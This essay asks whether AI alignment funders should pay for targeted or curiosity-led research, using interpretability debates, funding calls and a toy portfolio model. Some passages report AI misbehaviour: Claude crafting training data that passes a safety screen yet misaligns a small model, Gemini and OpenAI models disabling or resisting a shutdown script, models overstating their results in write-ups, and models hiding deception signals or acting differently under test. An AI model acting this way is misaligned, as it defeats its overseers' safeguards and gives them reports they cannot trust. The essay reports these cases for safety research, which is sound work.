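Attempts to have AI do whole research projects have gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from work that was not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human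 method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

Neither study was specifically about alignment, and models have been improving quickly. An Anthropic trial in the same month was about alignment and had more success. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

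The difference may be that Claude had a score to aim at. It could check whether the data passed the screen, and the researchers could check whether the small model had gone wrong. That makes AI promising for finding holes in existing safeguards. It is harder to score a new safeguard meant to hold for a much more capable system, because nobody has such a system to test it on.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. A reader can catch this when there is a human method to compare with, but in alignment research there often isn't one. If developers train models to produce research papers that human reviewers like, the papers may become more persuasive without the research improving.

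## Should alignment funders pay for targeted or open-ended research?

If AI systems end up doing most alignment research, companies will already have paid for most of the work. In the meantime, charities and governments still have to choose between funding general AI research and funding alignment research. Within alignment, they also have to choose between work on specific failures and work that follows researchers' curiosity.

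### Why a grant adds little to general AI research

In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments, much of it on data centres for AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of best guesses from public information, lists about $550 million of AI safety giving for the same year, so the four companies spent about 700 times as much. The comparison is crude, because data centres also run ordinary software, the digest counts some grants twice, and AI companies pay for safety teams of their own, but these factors don't come close to explaining the gap.

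An extra $10 million would have raised the companies' investment by 0.0025% and the safety giving by about 1.8%. If general AI research is going to solve part of alignment as a by-product, it will do so at almost the same time with or without the grant. A funder could look for general research that no company wants to pay for, but would need some reason to think it helps with alignment, and research chosen for that reason is more or less open-ended alignment research.

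Alignment funding is also growing fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that the organization expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

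Money may no longer be the main shortage. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and when a grantmaking job goes unfilled, the money usually stays in an account. According to its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project working on them. Coefficient Giving is recruiting through both posts, so it has a reason to stress the shortage of people. But if it is right, funders choosing between targeted and open-ended research are mostly deciding how a small number of capable people will spend their time.

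### What Google DeepMind's team lost in 2024

Researchers have argued about this choice most openly in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, or working out everything a network has learned to do and how it does it. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped that aim to work on problems tied directly to safety.

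The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers that mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network trained to rebuild this list by adding up a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match one concept, such as "Paris" or "this is a test", so that people could read the model's activity as a list of concepts.

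The team judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the numbers with a given number of entries. The team found designs that scored better but had trouble interpreting the improvement. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one or knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let people do.

The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from readable concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including signs of whether a model knows anything about a person or place it is asked about. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field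 was putting into it. It thought it could have reached this conclusion much faster by testing the method on real tasks from the start.

This is a good argument for better measures, but a weaker one against open-ended research. The researchers had a number to work towards throughout 2024, but it was the wrong one, like the straight-line distance to the exit in Lehman and Stanley's maze. A targeted project could make the same mistake.

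### Two weeks to follow a hunch

The Google DeepMind team now starts most projects by choosing a goal that would help with future systems, then finds a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team suggests choosing another task if success on this one wouldn't change your mind about progress towards the goal.

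The team also tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looks like a machine trying to stay alive. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They never needed to look inside the model. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

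Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time. They pick a setting where useful discoveries are likely, explore freely for about two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether their idea is right. If they can't find one, they may extend the exploration once, again with a time limit. After that they should move on. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new types of network, needs longer.

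Two researchers the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, worked roughly like this. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it had been made from, and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The original model could backtrack fairly well once somebody wrote "Wait" for it, so they guessed that it mainly lacked the ability to tell when to backtrack. They found a way to test this idea only after they had it. They built a hybrid in which the reasoning model determined when to backtrack and the original model did the rest, and it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

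Even the team's main example of practical work, Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, began as a hunch. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group, wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. The group got its best results from a pattern based on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while he is looking for one.

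Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's group is a special case because it has unusually good judgement about what to pursue and is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, when there is plenty left to find. That seems fair. It means that the value of open-ended research depends heavily on who is doing it and what they have access to, which a general funding policy for or against it will not take into account.

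### Galileo, Newton and the case for curiosity

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, answered Nanda at a conference workshop the same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares practical interpretability with glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen sold spectacles to people who couldn't otherwise read. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own and increased its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no military purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter.

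A reader objected that Galileo had a reason to look up at the sky, since he was working on the great scientific questions of his day, including whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and edited the text. Galileo's work still counts as undirected by the definition used here, because he had no practical problem in mind. But it didn't solve a practical problem either, so while it shows that curiosity can change how people see the universe, it is little evidence of how often curiosity solves a named problem.

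Bau's goals are also broader than alignment. He wants to know what thinking is, and says we should pursue such questions even without a practical reason. He thinks the most important kind of interpretability is the kind that helps people understand more in a world full of intelligent machines. A funder could agree with all of this and still decide that the research should be paid for from a science budget rather than an alignment budget.

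Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in the comments on the DeepMind post that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will make a difference. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before they had developed their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world while considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years.

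Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental approaches. He expects incremental work, such as monitoring what models write while they reason, to reduce the risk substantially overall.

Ngo and Shah could both be right about history, since Project Hindsight found many small advances as well as the transistor. They disagree about whether incremental work will be enough for systems much smarter than people, and stories about Newton can't settle that. Ngo accepts that it might be enough, but thinks that would involve "getting lucky". He wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know beforehand that a system is safe. Shah thinks his methods could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could know in advance that they would.

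The Google DeepMind team partly agrees with Ngo. In response to the objection that it is giving up breakthroughs for quick wins, the team writes, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much curiosity-led work there should be, but they want some of the field to do it. They think researchers currently do too much of it because they enjoy it.

### Can anyone understand a whole network?

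Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the old aim a few days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares current methods to fixing a program by making it print occasional messages, which give the programmer a little information and often mislead. A debugger shows everything the program is doing, so it quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about.

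Gao also argues that future AI will probably look very different from today's. If people know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know whether it will still work on the next system. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes broken software by changing settings at random until it runs.

He also says the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model by identifying over two dozen of its components, which together contain more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check an explanation, they replace everything outside the chosen parts with average values and see whether the model still behaves the same.

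That is a big improvement, but Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair. His team trains new models designed to be easy to understand, whereas the earlier researchers explained a model that already existed. He also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. In January 2026 another post, *AlgZoo*, offered "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", while commercial models have many billions.

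One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand an AI model, even in principle, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in their head. Someone who explains only part of a model can't rule out a hidden structure elsewhere that makes the explanation wrong. The commenter also asked how "ambitious" research differs from practical research if it only means doing better than today's practical methods. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue.

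Another commenter pointed out a limit of the practical methods. If developers find a sign of deception inside a model and train against it, the model may learn to hide the sign. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. But the same commenter thought "promising" should mean promising given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

So Gao and Nanda agree that researchers should test their ideas against evidence often, and Gao's work is open-ended but carefully measured. A funder can ask for good measurement without asking for a safety application. Whether to ask for a safety application as well depends largely on how long the funder can wait for one.

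### What alignment funders pay for now

The main calls and grants fall on both sides. The labels in the last column are judgements based on the published aims and rules.

| Call or grant | Money | What the funder looks for | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project, first round | £27 million for 60 projects | Relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and a capable team | Targeted aim, wide choice of field |
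| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Work in 21 listed areas | Mostly targeted |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution | $160 million | Several lines of theory and experiment in one organisation | Mostly open-ended |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above, per project | A few core questions from its research agenda, pursued deeply | Mixed |
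| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Ways to detect and reduce deception by AI models | Targeted |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees of safety for particular uses of AI | Targeted |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and companies. Its backers include ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution of $7.5 million, meant to support ideas that people can pursue outside the big companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

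UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* requires applicants to address one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, or how to build systems that don't try. Applicants can come from almost any field. Two Stanford researchers won money to make the outcome of AI training more predictable, and a group led by economists from Yale and MIT is applying the theory of incentives to AI. This approach is close to what Stokes called use-inspired basic research.

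The Alignment Project's payment rules are stricter than its limits on topics. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants for deliverables and a timeline, and says grants are normally paid monthly in arrears, after teams report on milestones. A team that changes direction every two weeks, as DeepMind's does, might find this awkward. The project is also closed for now, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

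In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy was especially interested in stress tests of existing safety methods and practical uses of interpretability. It set a higher bar for conceptual work, for new kinds of AI model that are easier to understand, and for "moonshots" aimed at superintelligence, though it acknowledged that all current approaches might be inadequate for superintelligent systems.

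A year later the same funder, under its new name, made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, an organisation whose purpose is to work on the harder problem. Its researchers come from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and from the research group Timaeus. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. It is pursuing several approaches and says all of them could fail.

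Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a process that took six weeks from the first conversation. Of the total, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. These conditions concern the organisation's capacity to use the money and, unlike milestones, leave researchers free to change their minds about the science.

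Schmidt Sciences, a charity set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, says it wants ambitious projects but lists "we will explore…" as an example of a vague method that makes a proposal uncompetitive. It also expects applicants to say what people will learn if the project fails. This is a sensible question for open-ended research, and the Virus Cancer Program's planners would have struggled to answer it in 1964. In its separate interpretability call, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences names deception as the problem from the start.

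### How the historical record applies

Funders who expect very powerful AI within a few years have a good reason to prefer targeted work, since the results of open-ended research may become useful too late. In TRACES, the great majority of the undirected steps happened more than ten years before an innovation. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five years. The delay might be shorter in AI than it was for ferrites, since in 2026 mathematicians used a model's unexpected disproof within weeks, but few funders could safely plan on a short delay.

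Targeted research also needs methods to build on, which exist for some alignment problems. Researchers can already read a model's reasoning, look for warning signs in its internal activity and steer that activity, so they can reasonably set out to detect when models recognise that they are being tested. Overseeing systems much smarter than people looks more like the search for an HIV vaccine, where Open Philanthropy wrote that the remaining barriers are unlikely to be straightforward engineering and seem to require fundamental research. The record of large programmes suggests that funders of this oversight work should expect deadlines to slip and should back several approaches rather than one detailed plan.

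The choice also depends on what other people will do anyway. Resolution claims that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Google DeepMind's team thinks that too many interpretability researchers are following their curiosity. Both claims could be true if companies neglect theory and academics neglect safety applications, but each also supports what the people making it want to do. Nobody seems to have counted how much research of each kind is being done. Companies will probably fix failures that embarrass them or annoy customers, so a charity would probably be more useful funding work on failures that customers won't notice and on theory that won't produce results soon.

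Spillovers are a benefit in medicine, but alignment research that makes AI more capable may leave less time to make it safe. Human feedback is the best-known example. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, presents two others as successes, though an alignment funder might consider them harmful. In 2013, two researchers used a method for seeing what a network responds to and found a better image classifier. The discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, later led to better designs for another type of model.

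Open-ended research isn't clearly riskier than targeted research. General knowledge about how networks learn probably has more uses than targeted results do, but people working on a specific alignment problem developed training on human feedback. In the NIH data, research funded by commissioned grants strayed from its topic slightly more than other research did. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked whether curiosity had also driven most AI progress, at least until recently, which is a fair worry about funding more curiosity-driven research.

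Funders can at least review projects one by one and decide what to publish. Resolution publishes by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. Even so, one of its new groups reports in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it had feared the effort to automate alignment research might also improve AI in general, though the group's best guess was that Resolution would avoid this.

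### A portfolio under two deadlines

An example with invented numbers shows how the deadline and the missing ingredients interact. A funder has $10 million a year for one alignment problem. There is a 50% chance that all the necessary ingredients exist. Otherwise, one is missing. If they all exist, targeted work with the whole budget solves the problem at a rate of 0.2 a year. If one is missing, targeted work achieves nothing until open-ended work finds it, which happens at a rate of 0.1 a year if open-ended work gets the whole budget. Each rate is proportional to the share of the budget that kind of work gets.

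With everything in targeted work, the chance of success within five years is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5), or 63%, if the ingredients exist and zero if they don't. The average is 32%. If targeted work gets 80% of the money, the two chances become 55% and 3%, with an average of 29%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Split of the budget | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
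| All targeted | 32% | 50% |
| 80% targeted, 20% open-ended | 29% | 68% |
| Half and half | 22% | 78% |

Spending a fifth of the budget on open-ended work lowers the chance of success by three percentage points under the short deadline and raises it by 18 under the long one. A funder who thinks the two deadlines equally likely would put the overall chance at about 41% with all the money in targeted work, 49% with the 80–20 split and 50% with an even split. Open-ended work alone would never succeed in this example, because turning the ingredient into a solution takes targeted work.

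The answer also depends on the other inputs. If the chance that the ingredients exist is only 20%, the 80–20 split does slightly better than all-targeted spending even within five years (13.4% against 12.6%). So people with the same deadline can favor different budgets because they disagree about how much is already known.

The example also assumes that nobody else will find the missing ingredient. If universities or AI companies are likely to find it, a small funder can leave that search to them and put more into targeted work. But if the tenth project on a familiar failure adds much less than the first, a mixture of targeted and open-ended research looks better than it does in the example. The example also leaves out harmful spillovers.

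### Alignment may have no moon landing

The directed programmes that did best usually had a clear test of success, such as whether Apollo had reached the Moon, but alignment has no agreed test of this kind. Proxy tasks are meant to fill the gap, but Google DeepMind warns that researchers can succeed on the task and miss the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and fail against a model that deceives people carefully.

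Researchers can sometimes build a test with a known answer. In one experiment, a team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it. This is much closer to a vaccine trial than most safety tests. But the training data was available to the researchers looking for the goal and included some obviously suspicious documents, so some researchers could succeed with little more than a clever text search. The training data behind a real hidden goal might contain no such documents.

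Tests like these are better at finding failures than at proving success. Targeted research can therefore do quite well at part of the job, such as showing that a safeguard breaks, but it is harder to say when a safeguard is good enough for a system that doesn't exist yet. Resolution hopes theory can help, for example by proving that a training method becomes safe given enough time and data. Such proofs would rest on assumptions that real networks don't strictly meet, so Resolution also wants to check them with experiments.

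People working on past programmes could also learn from disasters. Many rockets blew up before one carried people to the Moon, and the failure of an early polio vaccine didn't prevent researchers from developing a better one. If a very capable AI system escaped human control, there might not be a second attempt. An AI system might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which a rocket can't do. Among past problems, HIV is probably the closest to one that changes in response to attempts to control it, because it mutates to avoid the immune system.

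A solution also has to reach the people who build AI. The US government ordered the atomic bomb and then used it, but a charity that pays for a safer way to train models depends on companies to adopt it. According to Resolution, no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Nanda's team sees the same problem with its own methods and thinks nobody will use one that is too complicated. Even when the research is open-ended, a funder could ask applicants early on which company would use their result and what it would cost to run.
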